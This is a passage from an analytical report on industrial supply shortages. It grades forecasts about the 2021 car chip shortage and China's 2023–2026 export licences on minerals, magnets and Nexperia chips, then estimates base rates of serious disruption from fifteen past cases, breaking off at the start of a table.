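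Carmakers had almost no stock of the chips they needed most. The surplus that appeared in the summer of 2022 was of other chips, held by other companies. Micron planned to store some of its output and sell it later to protect prices, according to Euronews (2022).

### What carmakers managed to change

Some carmakers managed without particular chips. Tesla, which writes much of its own software, rewrote it so that its cars could use microcontrollers that were easier to buy. Bloomberg had expected in January 2021 that carmakers with more software and chip expertise would cope better than those whose strength was mechanical manufacturing. Other companies left out some high-end features that needed scarce chips. These changes saved some production, but it is hard to estimate how much, because counts of lost vehicles do not show how many more would have been lost without them.

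Giving priority to expensive models protected profits more than output. Suppose a company plans to build 50 cheap cars that earn $1,000 each and 50 expensive ones that earn $5,000 each, for a total profit of $300,000. If it has chips for only 90 cars and drops ten of the cheap ones, output falls by 10 percent and profit by about 3 percent. If the shortage also lets the company end a $500 discount on every car, it earns $335,000, more than planned. S&P Global Mobility reported that some carmakers ended the two years of low volumes with stronger profits. Car buyers paid for part of those profits through higher prices.

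Carmakers also began to deal with chipmakers directly. Hetzner (2021), in *'We want to be in control'*, reported that by September 2021 carmakers had lost faith in their suppliers and wanted more control. Ford formed a partnership with GlobalFoundries, and GM announced one with seven chipmakers. Chip companies were expected to invest close to $150 billion in 2021, up from a previous record of no more than $115 billion, but most of the new capacity could not open in time to help that year.

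### Grading the shortage

| Forecast | What it claimed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Huber, January 2021 | Scattered closures, with losses nowhere near those of 2020 | Failed, as losses reached about two-thirds of the 2020 fall |
| Blunt, January 2021 | Effects through the first half, perhaps into the third quarter | Failed, much too short |
| AlixPartners, January to September 2021 | 2.2 million, then 3.9 million, then 7.7 million vehicles lost | Failed, too low each time |
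| Hanebeck, May 2021 | Tight supply in 2022, new capacity in 2023 | Held for car chips |
| Källenius, September 2021 | Shortages into 2023, but milder | Held |
| Su, September 2021 | Easing from late 2022 | Held, though consumer chips eased sooner |
| Gelsinger, spring 2022 | The overall shortage lasts into 2024 | Failed for computer and phone chips |
| Antlitz, April 2022 | Structural undersupply until 2024 | Partly held, but few cars were lost by 2023 |

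The 2021 chip shortage was level 3, because carmakers lost output for well over a year. It was not level 4, because the industry still built most of the vehicles it had planned and no carmaker faced a worldwide halt without a restart date. Nobody made a trigger claim that could be scored, because the cancelled orders of 2020 had already caused the shortage before the forecasts began. The claims about net loss failed because they underestimated it, unlike those about neon, helium and gas. The claim that car plants would stop was correct. Forecasts of how long the disruption would last were too short in early 2021 and sometimes too long a year later.

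## Export licences aimed at particular buyers: magnets, gallium and Nexperia chips

The shortages in this section began with restrictions that China deliberately imposed between 2023 and 2026 on metals, magnets and, in one dispute, car chips, unlike the chip shortage of 2021, which nobody planned. Enough rare earths got past China's 2010 quotas to keep Japanese factories running. The newer restrictions used export licences, which are harder to get around and should therefore do more damage.

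### What a licence can do that a quota cannot

A quota limits how many tonnes leave the country, and whoever pays most gets them. A licence permits an exporter to sell a particular product to a particular buyer for a stated use. Suppose Chinese exporters sell 100 tonnes of a metal a year, 30 of them to a country that China wants to punish. If China sets a quota of 70 tonnes, that country can still get its 30 tonnes by outbidding the others. With licences, China can withhold those 30 tonnes from that country and still supply everyone else in full.

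Licences also make smuggling and resale riskier, because a trader who passes the metal to anyone other than the end user named on the licence may never get another one. Prices suggest that this works. In October 2026 yttrium, a rare earth used in jet engines and chipmaking equipment, cost $9 a kilogram in China and $1,150 to $1,175 elsewhere, according to Наумова (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant of a Financial Times report. Anyone who smuggled out 20 kilograms could have made about $23,000. Such a wide gap would be unlikely to last if smuggling were easy.

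Licences leave a gap, since a company that cannot get magnets may still be able to buy a finished motor that contains them. They also create delays that may be unintended, though outsiders find it hard to tell these from deliberate restriction. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett 2026), a briefing for the monitoring group Global Trade Alert, cites the European Union's trade commissioner, who said that China had approved half of licence applications in October 2025 and that the paperwork exceeded its officials' capacity.

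### Gallium and germanium

Chipmakers use gallium and germanium in some specialised chips, and germanium also goes into infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produced about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium when it began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chip technology, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

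Weeks before the ban, the US Geological Survey estimated that a one-year halt in China's gallium and germanium exports to all countries would cost the US economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of GDP. It expected the price of gallium to rise by more than 150 percent and that of germanium by 26 percent. By September 2025 germanium cost almost $5,000 a kilogram, nearly five times its price at the start of 2023, although China was still selling to other countries. Panic buying probably explains much of the difference between the forecast and actual price rise, as it did for neon in 2022.

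The ban applied only to the United States, so banned minerals also reached American buyers through third countries. American companies imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, and much of it was probably Chinese. The editor of the newsletter that published the essay by Wang and colleagues on the 2010 dispute had expected something like this, writing that American firms could use trade diversion just as well as the Chinese chip companies Huawei and SMIC had.

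No American chipmaker announced a stoppage for lack of gallium or germanium. In November 2025 China suspended the ban for a year, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remained in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Civilian buyers still need licences.

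### The magnet licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for the magnets that contain them. Evenett puts China's share of magnet manufacturing at 93 percent.

China's magnet exports to the United States fell to 46.4 tonnes in May, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). That was more than 90 percent below the normal monthly flow of about 560 tonnes implied by Evenett's figures for earlier years. Some manufacturers held only about a week's stock.

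On 9 May, trade groups for American carmakers and parts suppliers warned the Trump administration that a lack of magnets could force companies to cut production or even shut assembly lines. A few plants did stop production. Ford closed its Chicago Explorer plant for a week in May, and Suzuki halted most Swift production in Japan from 26 May until the middle of June. In early June the European suppliers' association said that several production lines and plants had shut, and that China had granted only about a quarter of the hundreds of licences the association's members had applied for.

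Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, cut its April–September production plan for its first electric car from 26,500 to 8,200. It kept its full-year target of about 67,000, intending to catch up later. The delay counts as lost output over those six months, but perhaps not over the full year.

The shortage eased after American and Chinese negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. China agreed to speed up approvals, and the United States soon lifted restrictions it had placed in May on exports of chip-design software. Magnet shipments to the United States rose to 353 tonnes in June and almost 590 in August, slightly above their earlier average.

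A carmaker with a week's stock of magnets and no other source would have stood idle from mid-April into June. The stoppages that companies reported lasted from one week to about three. Most carmakers must therefore have held more stock, received a licence earlier or found another supplier. Hardly any had time to redesign a motor.

### The October controls and the Busan truce

On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider controls, most of which were to begin on 1 December. Companies anywhere in the world would have needed Chinese approval to export magnets if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the magnets' value, or if the companies had used Chinese technology to make them. A $1,000 batch of German magnets containing $1 of Chinese dysprosium would have required approval. China would have refused most licences for military users. One assessment that Evenett cites found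 that an American company might have needed permission to export a processor from its own factory to an American laboratory.

Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. On 30 October he and President Xi Jinping met near Busan, in South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce. China suspended the October controls and promised general licences, which last a year and cover a set volume for each customer. In return, the United States postponed for a year a rule extending its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, which would have affected thousands of Chinese groups. The licence requirements of April 2025 remained in force.

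By December, European officials reported that China was approving about 75 percent of applications, up from 50 percent in October. According to reports Evenett collected, general licences favoured buyers with a purchasing record and did little for smaller producers.

### Nexperia

A second shortage was under way when the presidents met. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. It sent about 70 percent of the chips it made in Europe to China for packaging, which encloses each chip in a protective case, so the chokepoint was a packaging plant there.

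On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a law from 1952 to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. By the end of the month the European carmakers' association ACEA was warning that assembly lines might stop within days.

Honda was hit hardest. It cut output at its American and Canadian plants in the last week of October and stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October. It estimated the loss at about 110,000 vehicles, which is just over 1 percent of what the whole industry lost in the 2021 chip shortage. European carmakers mostly kept their lines running.

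After the Busan meeting China agreed to exempt civilian shipments, and chip exports resumed about a week into November, after a ban of about five weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese halves continued to dispute wafers and payment, and Honda stopped some plants in Japan and China again for several days around the New Year.

### Who received the magnets after Busan

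Evenett compared China's exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with the same six months in each of the four previous years. This removes seasonal swings, and six months is long enough to smooth out single large shipments. Total magnet exports were higher than in any of those earlier periods, but the increase was unevenly shared.

| Destination | Magnets, November 2025 to April 2026 | Compared with the four-year average |
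|---|---|---|
| World | 33,200 tonnes | 25 percent above |
| Japan | 1,400 tonnes | 50 percent above |
| European Union | 14,100 tonnes | 36 percent above |
| South Korea | 3,690 tonnes | 29 percent above |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | 4,590 tonnes | 22 percent above |
| United Kingdom | 314 tonnes | 4 percent below |
| United States | 3,060 tonnes | 9 percent below |

The United States, which had negotiated the truce, received fewer magnets than in any of the four earlier periods and no yttrium metal. Evenett suspects that China is following a policy of "divide and rule", supplying some partners generously so that they have more to lose by opposing it.

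The evidence for that motive is suggestive at best. The American shortfall was only about 290 tonnes over six months, while the rest of the world received roughly 6,900 tonnes more than usual. Slightly weaker American demand, or more imports of ready-made motors, could explain the shortfall. Total exports were about 6,600 tonnes above the average, or some six weeks of normal shipments. Buyers adding that much stock after the scare of 2025 could account for the whole increase. If so, the record exports are partly a result of fear and will not last.

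By July 2026, China's magnet exports to the world were 3.6 percent lower than a year earlier, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. The United States bought 512 tonnes in August, down 13 percent. The consultancy Capital Economics thought China was testing the limits of the truce by approving licences more slowly.

### Japan, the buyer without a truce

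In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japanese forces could become involved in a war over Taiwan. China responded by withholding several minerals, and in January 2026 it tightened its controls on Japan. Takaichi has refused to retract her remarks. The dispute is therefore the best evidence of what targeted licensing does when neither government gives way.

Two accounts of China's exports to Japan differ mostly because they counted different things. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) described China as choking shipments, while Evenett found no support for the claim that China had cut off Japanese buyers. Evenett looked at magnets and pure metals up to April, leaving out oxides and other compounds, but the restrictions fell hardest on yttrium compounds and on tungsten, which is not a rare earth.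 The two accounts do conflict on dysprosium, since the newspaper reported no exports to Japan since October 2025 and Evenett's customs data show some after that date.

Magnet shipments to Japan weakened after Evenett's data ended. They fell to 111 tonnes in July, 52 percent below a year earlier, and recovered to about 212 tonnes in August. China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026) reports the August figure as a 17 percent fall from a year earlier. But Evenett's benchmark works out at roughly 156 tonnes a month, which puts July 29 percent below normal and August 36 percent above it.

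Yttrium is a much clearer case. China sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide from January to September 2026, 98 percent less than the 887 tonnes it sent a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *日媒：中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo. Japan also bought from other countries, so its total yttrium imports fell less, by 74 percent in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026).

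If that 74 percent is roughly right for the whole year, a user that kept working normally from November 2025 to November 2026 needed nearly nine months of stock (0.74 × 12 = 8.9), unless it used less yttrium or found material not counted in customs figures. A large maker of electronic components told Kyodo that it was relying on its stocks. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan's yttrium would run out within months, but the government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, denied this.

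Tungsten users had a better alternative in recycled scrap. China's exports of tungsten carbide, which is used in tools that cut car parts, had been zero for six months by July. Mitsubishi Materials now gets about 70 percent of its tungsten from scrap, and Sumitomo Electric also relies more on recycling. Japanese companies have built up recycling since the embargo of 2010, so they had some protection this time, as chipmakers did after the neon scare of 2014.

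By July, company filings showed the shortage beginning to affect the wider Japanese economy, according to *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026). The harm has been uneven, and China seems to have intended that. China has kept exporting light rare earths, which its controls do not cover, and Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* found that the stalled goods were mainly ones the defence industry uses.

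### What happened when the truce ran out

The suspension of the October 2025 controls was due to end on 10 November 2026. In September, Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026), republished from The Conversation, warned that the controls' return could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets.

On 9 November China extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspended controls cover five more rare earths, some processing technology and some battery and graphite materials, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Because the extension is so short, companies must plan for the controls to return this winter.

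The whole trade truce expires on the same day in January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, called the separate extension for gallium and germanium a continued suspension and "not an elimination of China's export-control regime" (Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The day after China announced that extension, Washington said it planned new tariffs on several trading partners, including 20 percent on China.

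### Did industry cope, or did governments give way?

One reading of these episodes is that supply chains proved tougher than the warnings implied. Few car plants stopped, and most of those that did were down for less than a month. Magnet exports recovered within about four months. Traders brought antimony in through third countries. Japan has gone a year without most of its Chinese yttrium, and the main Japanese users are still operating.

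The stoppages may instead have been short because the threat succeeded. Germany replaced its Russian gas in 2022, but carmakers replaced almost none of the magnets they were missing in the spring of 2025. They waited for China to resume sales, which it did after Washington made concessions. The United States gave up its curbs on design software in the summer and deferred its blacklist rule in the autumn. The Dutch government suspended its order at Nexperia. On this view, the short stoppages reflect how quickly governments yielded and are poor evidence of how long factories could have lasted.

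The second reading fits magnets and Nexperia better. In both cases, production recovered when exports resumed, too soon for new factories or designs to have contributed much. This does not mean that China simply won, because both sides retreated from measures that would have hurt them. China also faced a tariff of 100 percent, suspended its widest controls before they took effect, and allowed exports of Nexperia's chips to resume while the Dutch order was still in force.

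Japan's experience supports the first reading, though only for a partial restriction. Its government has not given way, and its industry has coped with the loss by using stocks, scrap and other suppliers. But stocks are running down, and China has kept selling Japan most of the magnets it wants. No country has yet faced a full magnet embargo lasting a year, which would be a much harder test.

Shortages can end through political settlement, as well as through stocks, rationing, price, substitution and new supply. A settlement can work faster than any of these except stocks, because a ministry can restart exports in days while a new magnet plant takes years. But it is harder to forecast, and it leaves the chokepoint in place, so a company that stops for three weeks and then resumes buying from the same supplier can be stopped again by the next dispute.

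### Scoring the export controls

| Forecast | What it claimed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| US Geological Survey, November 2024 | A US loss of $3.4 billion if China stopped all gallium and germanium exports for a year | Untested, because China banned sales only to the United States |
| Wang and colleagues, December 2024 | No simple or near-term end to the US-Chinese dispute | Held, since China has suspended the ban but not repealed it |
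| American car and parts makers, May 2025 | A lack of magnets could shut assembly lines | Too vague to score, though a few lines did shut |
| ACEA, October 2025 | Stoppages might be days away | Too vague to score, and most European lines kept running |
| The Conversation, September 2026 | Controls returning on 10 November could halt production from phones to fighter jets | Untested, because China extended the suspension |
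| Financial Times, October 2026 | Japan's yttrium will run out within months | Untested until early 2027 |

The gallium and germanium disruption reached level 1, because prices soared but chip output held steady. The claim about what would trigger the disruption was correct. The claim about net losses is untested because the Geological Survey's scenario never occurred. Claims about a stoppage and how long it would last are also untested.

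The 2025 magnet shortage was level 2 for the car industry as a whole, although Suzuki and the Indian carmakers lost output for weeks and would be level 3 on their own. The claim about the trigger was correct. American buyers' net loss was close to the headline share in May but little more than a third in June. Plants did stop, as carmakers had warned, but nobody had predicted how many would stop or for how long, so those two claims are too vague to score.

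The Nexperia disruption was also level 2 for the industry and level 3 for Honda. The warnings began after China had imposed its ban, so they contained no trigger claim to score. In its warning, ACEA gave no figure for the net loss or the length of a stoppage.

Japan's 2026 shortage is provisionally level 2, because China has rationed supplies by buyer and by use while most of Japanese industry has kept producing. The trigger claim held, but the net loss claim failed for yttrium where forecasters treated the 98 percent fall in Chinese shipments as Japan's total loss of supply. The grade would rise to 3 if users now relying on stockpiles had to stop production before China eased its restrictions or other suppliers made up the shortfall.

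## How often the predictions came true

Fifteen supply scares since 1978 meet the criteria for the count, some more clearly than others. The named industry lost weeks or more of output (level 3) in two of them, and it never halted with no restart in sight (level 4). After a small correction for the short list, the base rate is about 18 percent for level 3 or worse and about 6 percent for level 4. Both figures are imprecise, and the level 4 figure is above zero only because of the correction.

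### Which cases qualify

This section includes a forecast if a named source made it publicly on a known date, if it said an industry would stop or shrink badly for lack of a named input, and if the event expected to cause the shortage happened. Forecasts hedged with "might" or "could" are included because leaving them out would reduce the sample to about five cases.

This count excludes JPMorgan's forecast of $380 oil, Wood Mackenzie's forecast of a recession if the Strait of Hormuz stayed shut all year, and the warning about Chinese controls returning in November 2026, because the events that would have triggered them did not occur. It also excludes gallium and germanium, because the US Geological Survey had expected their loss to cost 0.01 percent of GDP, which is not a prediction of collapse.

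Two entries are weak as predictions. The closest thing to a forecast of the 1978 cobalt shortage is a British MP's question in Parliament about the "present crisis" in supplies (Hansard, 1978). The first estimates of car output lost to the chip shortage appeared in January 2021, after plants had already cut production.

### Five more cases

Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, mined 47 percent of the world's cobalt in 1977, according to a minister's answer in Hansard. In May 1978 rebels cut the power to its main mines. Panic buying helped drive the price from $5.20 a pound in 1977 to $25 in early 1979, although Zaire produced more cobalt in 1978 than in an average year from 1975 to 1977 (Alonso, Field and colleagues, *Material Availability and the Supply Chain*). The Zairean supplier rationed its customers. American ceramics makers cut their average use by two-thirds between 1975–77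 and 1979–81, but total American use fell by only about 7 percent, so cobalt is level 2.

On 4 July 1993 an explosion closed a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan that made about 60 percent of the world's supply of a resin for chip housings. Open-market memory prices more than doubled in four weeks, and the US Semiconductor Industry Association acknowledged that computer companies faced "severe consequences" unless resin production resumed quickly, according to *Real Chip Shortage or Just a Panic* (1993). Sumitomo restarted the plant in time to avert the shortage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications*, so the case is level 1.

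The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 knocked out the world's top producer of advanced silicon wafers, according to McKinsey Global Institute's *Risk, resilience, and rebalancing in global value chains* (2020). It also damaged a plant that supplied resin to nearly half of the world's chipmakers, and Supply Chain Management Review forecast a global resin shortage that would delay chip production and raise costs. World chip sales in 2011 were still slightly higher than in 2010, which suggests level 1.

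That autumn, floods in Thailand swamped factories that made roughly a quarter of the world's hard drives. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors in October that an industry-wide shortage of drives was almost certain. In December Intel cut its sales forecast for the quarter by about $1 billion, or 7 percent, because computer makers could not get enough drives. The case therefore barely reaches level 3 for personal computers.

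In July 2019 Japan began requiring a licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used in chips and displays. Japan made an estimated 70 to 90 percent of the world's supply of these chemicals. The Korea Economic Research Institute, a think tank close to big business, estimated that a 30 percent shortage of chip materials would cut Korean GDP by 2.2 percent. Japan kept approving shipments, Korean companies lined up other suppliers, and neither Samsung nor SK hynix reported a stoppage, so the case is level 0.

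### The count

| Forecast | Trigger | Headline share | Level | What absorbed most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British MP, 1978: a crisis in cobalt | Rebels cut power to Zaire's mines | 47 percent | 2 | The mines recovered |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 1993: severe consequences for computer makers | Fire at a resin plant | 60 percent | 1 | Rival makers, then stocks |
| Analysts cited by the American Security Project, 2010: a global rare earth shortage | China's quota cut and embargo | 97 percent | 1 | Leaks past the quota |
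| Supply Chain Management Review, 2011: delays in chipmaking | Earthquake in Japan | Resin for nearly half of chipmakers | 1 | The plants restarted |
| Cook, 2011: a shortage of hard drives | Floods in Thailand | About 25 percent | 3 | Nothing in time |
| Korea Economic Research Institute, 2019: GDP down 2.2 percent | Japan's licences for chip chemicals | 70 to 90 percent | 0 | Japan approved exports |
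| AlixPartners, 2021: millions of cars lost | Cancelled chip orders and full factories | No single source | 3 | Nothing in time |
| MIT Sloan Management Review, 2022: shock waves from carmaking to appliances | Ukrainian neon plants closed | 45 to 54 percent | 1 | Other suppliers, mainly Chinese |
| Kullmann, 2022: a standstill in Germany | Russia stopped its gas | 55 percent | 2 | Other exporters |
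| Wccftech, 2024: severe disruption of chipmaking | Hurricane closed quartz plants | Most of the supply | 0 | Stocks |
| American car and parts makers, 2025: closed assembly lines | China's magnet licences | 93 percent | 2 | China resumed sales |
| ACEA, 2025: assembly lines stopped within days | China barred Nexperia's exports | 70 percent of its European chips | 2 | China resumed sales |
| Johnson, 2026: chip plants slowed or shut | Attacks stopped Qatar's helium | 30 percent | 2 | Spare supply elsewhere |
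| Macquarie, 2026: oil at $200, with demand destroyed | Strait of Hormuz closed | About 20 percent | 2 | Other routes |
| Financial Times, 2026: Japan's yttrium gone within months | China's controls on Japan | Chinese sales down 98 percent | 2 | Stocks |

The raw share at level 3 or worse is 2 in 15, or 13 percent. At level 4 it is 0 in 15, but fifteen cases cannot show that collapse is impossible. A common correction adds one imaginary case that reached the level and one that did not. If k of n cases reached a level, the estimate is

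(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The rate is 3 ÷ 17, or 18 percent, for level 3 or worse and 1 ÷ 17, or 6 percent, for level 4.

The range around each estimate is wide. If every possible rate seemed equally likely before the first case, there is now a 90 percent chance that the true rate for level 3 or worse is between 5 and 34 percent, and a 95 percent chance that the rate for level 4 is below 17 percent. The 6 percent estimate for collapse mainly reflects how few cases there are, because the formula starts at 50 percent and gives a lower figure after each case without a collapse.

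### Rescoring the doubtful cases

The grade for hard drives depends on how much lost output counts. Market researchers found that computer shipments in the last quarter of 2011 were only about 1 percent lower than a year earlier, so level 2 would also be defensible. Three of the 2026 cases are unfinished. The grades change most when each case is graded by the industry or company that suffered most, instead of the industry the forecaster named.

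| Change to the scoring | Cases at level 3 or worse | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 18 percent |
| Hard drives lowered to level 2 | 1 of 15 | 12 percent |
| Cobalt and car chips removed as weak entries | 1 of 13 | 13 percent |
| Both of these changes | 0 of 13 | 7 percent |
| Unfinished 2026 cases removed | 2 of 12 | 21 percent |
| Every case graded by its worst-hit industry or company | 7 of 15 | 47 percent |

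The five cases that move up in the last row are German heavy industry in 2022, Suzuki in the magnet shortage, Honda in the Nexperia dispute, oil refining in 2026, and carmakers after the 2011 earthquake. After the earthquake, a shortage of Japanese sensors halted or cut car production in Germany, Spain, France and Louisiana, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw* (2011).

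The right figure depends on its use. The 18 percent figure suits a finance ministry that wants to know whether an industry will stop. A purchasing manager at a single carmaker is in a position more like Honda's, but 47 percent is still too high for a typical company because it describes the worst-hit company in each case. None of these changes produces a level 4.

### What absorbed the losses

Other suppliers or other routes did most to fill the gap in six cases (resin, rare earths, neon, German gas, helium and oil). In five more, the original supply resumed before users found a lasting replacement, either because engineers repaired the source (cobalt, and the Japanese plants in 2011) or because a government let exports through (Korea, magnets and Nexperia). Stocks did most to fill the gap in two cases (quartz and Japan's yttrium), and in the remaining two nothing worked fast enough.

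Substitution and new mines were not the main cause in any of the fifteen cases, although they often mattered later. Cobalt users found so many alternatives after 1978 that demand did not recover until the early 1990s, according to The Northern Miner's *Changes in the cobalt market*. Price and rationing were not main causes either, but they determined who got the remaining supplies, and high prices drew in the other suppliers.

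Assigning a single cause to each case oversimplifies somewhat. *Dealing with Mineral Shortages*, from the American research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the most likely interruption is one that industry can cover from its own stocks. Only two cases in the table fit that description neatly, but stocks gave extra time to respond in nearly all of them.

After the resin fire, the market research firm Dataquest (1993) listed the capacity and output of Japan's five makers. Sumitomo had made 7,500 of their combined 16,300 tonnes a year. Its four rivals had only 1,200 tonnes of idle capacity, enough to replace 16 percent of Sumitomo's output, which would leave the combined total down 39 percent. But Tech Monitor reported that August that Sumitomo had arranged to buy resin equal to more than half its usual output from other Japanese producers. Those producers may have had more idle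 capacity than Dataquest thought, or they may have taken resin from other customers.

At a net supply loss of 39 percent, two months of stock would have lasted about five months, until early December, around when the plant was running again. If rivals did replace half of Sumitomo's output, the loss was 23 percent and the same stock would have lasted almost nine months. Depending on which figure is right, the chip industry's stocks either barely covered the shortage or were never under much strain.

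### Cases grouped by time to replace

In seven cases, users could replace most of the missing supply within about six months. These were the Korean chemicals and the six cases in which other suppliers or routes helped most. None of the seven reached level 3, which gives an estimated probability of 1 ÷ 9, or 11 percent. Replacement would have taken longer in the other eight cases. Two of those reached level 3, which gives an estimate of 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent.

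This split relies on hindsight. Forecasters at the time expected replacements for Ukrainian neon, Russian gas and Chinese rare earths to take anywhere from nine months to 15 years. Moving those three cases into the slow group changes the estimates to 17 percent for the fast group and 23 percent for the slow one, a small difference. A forecaster who has only predicted replacement times should therefore put little weight on the split.

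The length of the outage separates the cases better. In five of the eight slow cases (cobalt, the 2011 plants, quartz, magnets and Nexperia), the failed source came back within weeks or months, so these cases don't show how long a replacement would have taken. In two others, hard drives and car chips, the shortage outlasted the stocks, and both reached level 3. Japan's yttrium users are still drawing on their stocks. An industry almost by definition stops if an irreplaceable input is unavailable for longer than the stocks last, so the hard part of such a forecast is estimating how long the source will be gone. No case in the table resembles a long loss of Taiwan's chip plants.

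### Why the list is not a fair sample

People remember scares that ended badly or began with a startling number, and that number can grow as the story is repeated. Reports at the time put the share of resin lost in 1993 at 50 to 60 percent. Twenty years later, *Industry analyst still unsure of the significance of Hynix fire* put it at over 90 percent and used the comparison with 1993 to predict a shortage after a fire at SK Hynix's memory-chip plant in China.

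That fire is half forgotten. The plant made between a tenth and a sixth of the world's main-memory chips, and the research firm TrendForce warned that the fire could affect shipments of 10 million smartphones and 11 million laptops within a month, according to Quartz's *How a little-noticed factory fire disrupted the global electronics supply*. Even fewer people will remember the fatal fire in August 2025 that stopped a Japanese plant making a gas used to clean chipmaking equipment. Kioxia, a memory-chip maker supplied by the plant, saw no immediate effect on production, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Gas Plant Fire Spurs Fears of Chip Supply Chain Disruption* (2025). If the list is missing ten scares that ended at level 2 or below, the count becomes 2 in 25 and the estimate falls to 11 percent.

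The famous cases also have unusual causes. *Adopting an objective approach to criticality assessment* (Hatayama and Tahara, 2018) sorted 448 disruptions in the supply of 22 metals into 19 causes. The most common were accidents, strikes, falls in the metal's price, natural disasters and policy disputes. Of the fifteen triggers in the table, ten were wars, rebellions or disputes between governments, and none was a strike or a fall in price. Low prices closed the Mountain Pass mine in 2015, but such closures rarely raise fears of a shortage.

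Several cases overlap. The neon and German gas cases both followed from the war in Ukraine, the helium and oil cases from the war in the Gulf, and the magnet and Nexperia disputes eased through the same talks between Washington and Beijing. Counting each pair once leaves 12 cases, two of them at level 3. This raises the estimate to 21 percent and widens the 90 percent range to between 7 and 41 percent.

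Warnings also prompt preparations that help prevent the predicted collapse. In at least four cases (neon, oil, helium and Japan's minerals), users or governments had built reserves, recycling or second sources after an earlier shock. If two of those four would have reached level 3 without these preparations, the rate would have been 5 ÷ 17, or 29 percent. The record therefore doesn't justify ignoring warnings, since it looks mild partly because people acted on earlier ones.

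Preparing for a shortage can also make it worse. The US government sold cobalt from its defence stockpile until 1976, then set out to rebuild it. Alonso and her colleagues think this removed a supplier and added a buyer just before the crisis.

Including missed onsets, the shortages that nobody forecast, would by contrast raise the estimate. The car chip shortage is on the list only because forecasts of it appeared once it was under way. The oil shocks of 1973, 1979 and 1990 are missing because the count has no dated forecast of a stoppage for them. If all three belong at level 3, which is debatable because other causes contributed to the recessions, the count becomes 5 in 18 and the estimate rises to 30 percent. That figure is a better guide to how often big shocks do serious damage, but it no longer measures how often predictions came true.

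### The chance that a trigger happens at all

Every rate so far applies only after a trigger has happened. Nearly all the forecasters in the table spoke after the fire, ban or closure, and only the German industrialists warned of a stoppage that had not begun. The chance of a shortage next year is the chance of a trigger multiplied by the chance that the trigger causes a shortage.

The US Geological Survey has produced the most systematic estimate of the odds of a supply disruption. In *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025) modelled more than 1,200 scenarios, covering 84 mineral commodities, in which a single country stops supplying a mineral to the United States for a year. They calculated the new price and quantity from spare capacity elsewhere and price elasticities, then estimated the lost GDP across 402 industries.

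A separate statistical model estimates how likely each scenario is, using records of past trade barriers. The average probability was 4 percent. The economists set 17 scenarios at 100 percent because China had already restricted or banned those exports.

If Russia stopped selling palladium, for example, the price would rise by 24 percent and the quantity available would fall by about 5 percent. The United States would lose about $1 billion, which at a probability of 4.1 percent is an expected loss of $40 million. Ranking by expected loss can hide the worst outcomes. If South Africa stopped selling rhodium, a metal used in catalytic converters, the loss would be $64 billion, 14 times as much as if China stopped selling samarium. Samarium still ranks higher because its probability of being cut off is 100 percent, compared with 4 percent for rhodium.

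The calculation uses the odds of any trade barrier, including quotas and licences, but the damage from a complete stop lasting a year. It counted China's magnet licences as certain, yet American buyers received only 9 percent fewer magnets than usual in the six months after the Busan truce. The model also assumes that no Chinese material reaches the United States through third countries, although antimony did. Both choices probably make the expected losses too high. The losses may be too low where two suppliers fail together, because the economists did not model Russia and South Africa cutting off palladium at the same time.

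As a rough check, suppose an industry depends on 25 chokepoints, each with a 4 percent chance of a trigger in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one trigger is 1 − 0.96^25, or 64 percent. If each trigger has an 18 percent chance of reaching level 3, the chance that at least one does so is about 16 percent a year, or once in six years. That is fairly close to the car industry's record, with serious losses in 2011 and 2021.

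Using 6 percent for level 4 in the same calculation implies a collapse about once every 17 years in each such industry, far more often than anyone has seen. So the base rate for collapse must be well below 6 percent, at least for triggers of ordinary size.

McKinsey's estimates cover disruptions of any cause, including cyberattacks and bankrupt suppliers. McKinsey surveyed 35 experts in carmaking, pharmaceuticals, aerospace and electronics about how often their industries have these disruptions.

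| Length of disruption | How often it occurs |
|---|---|
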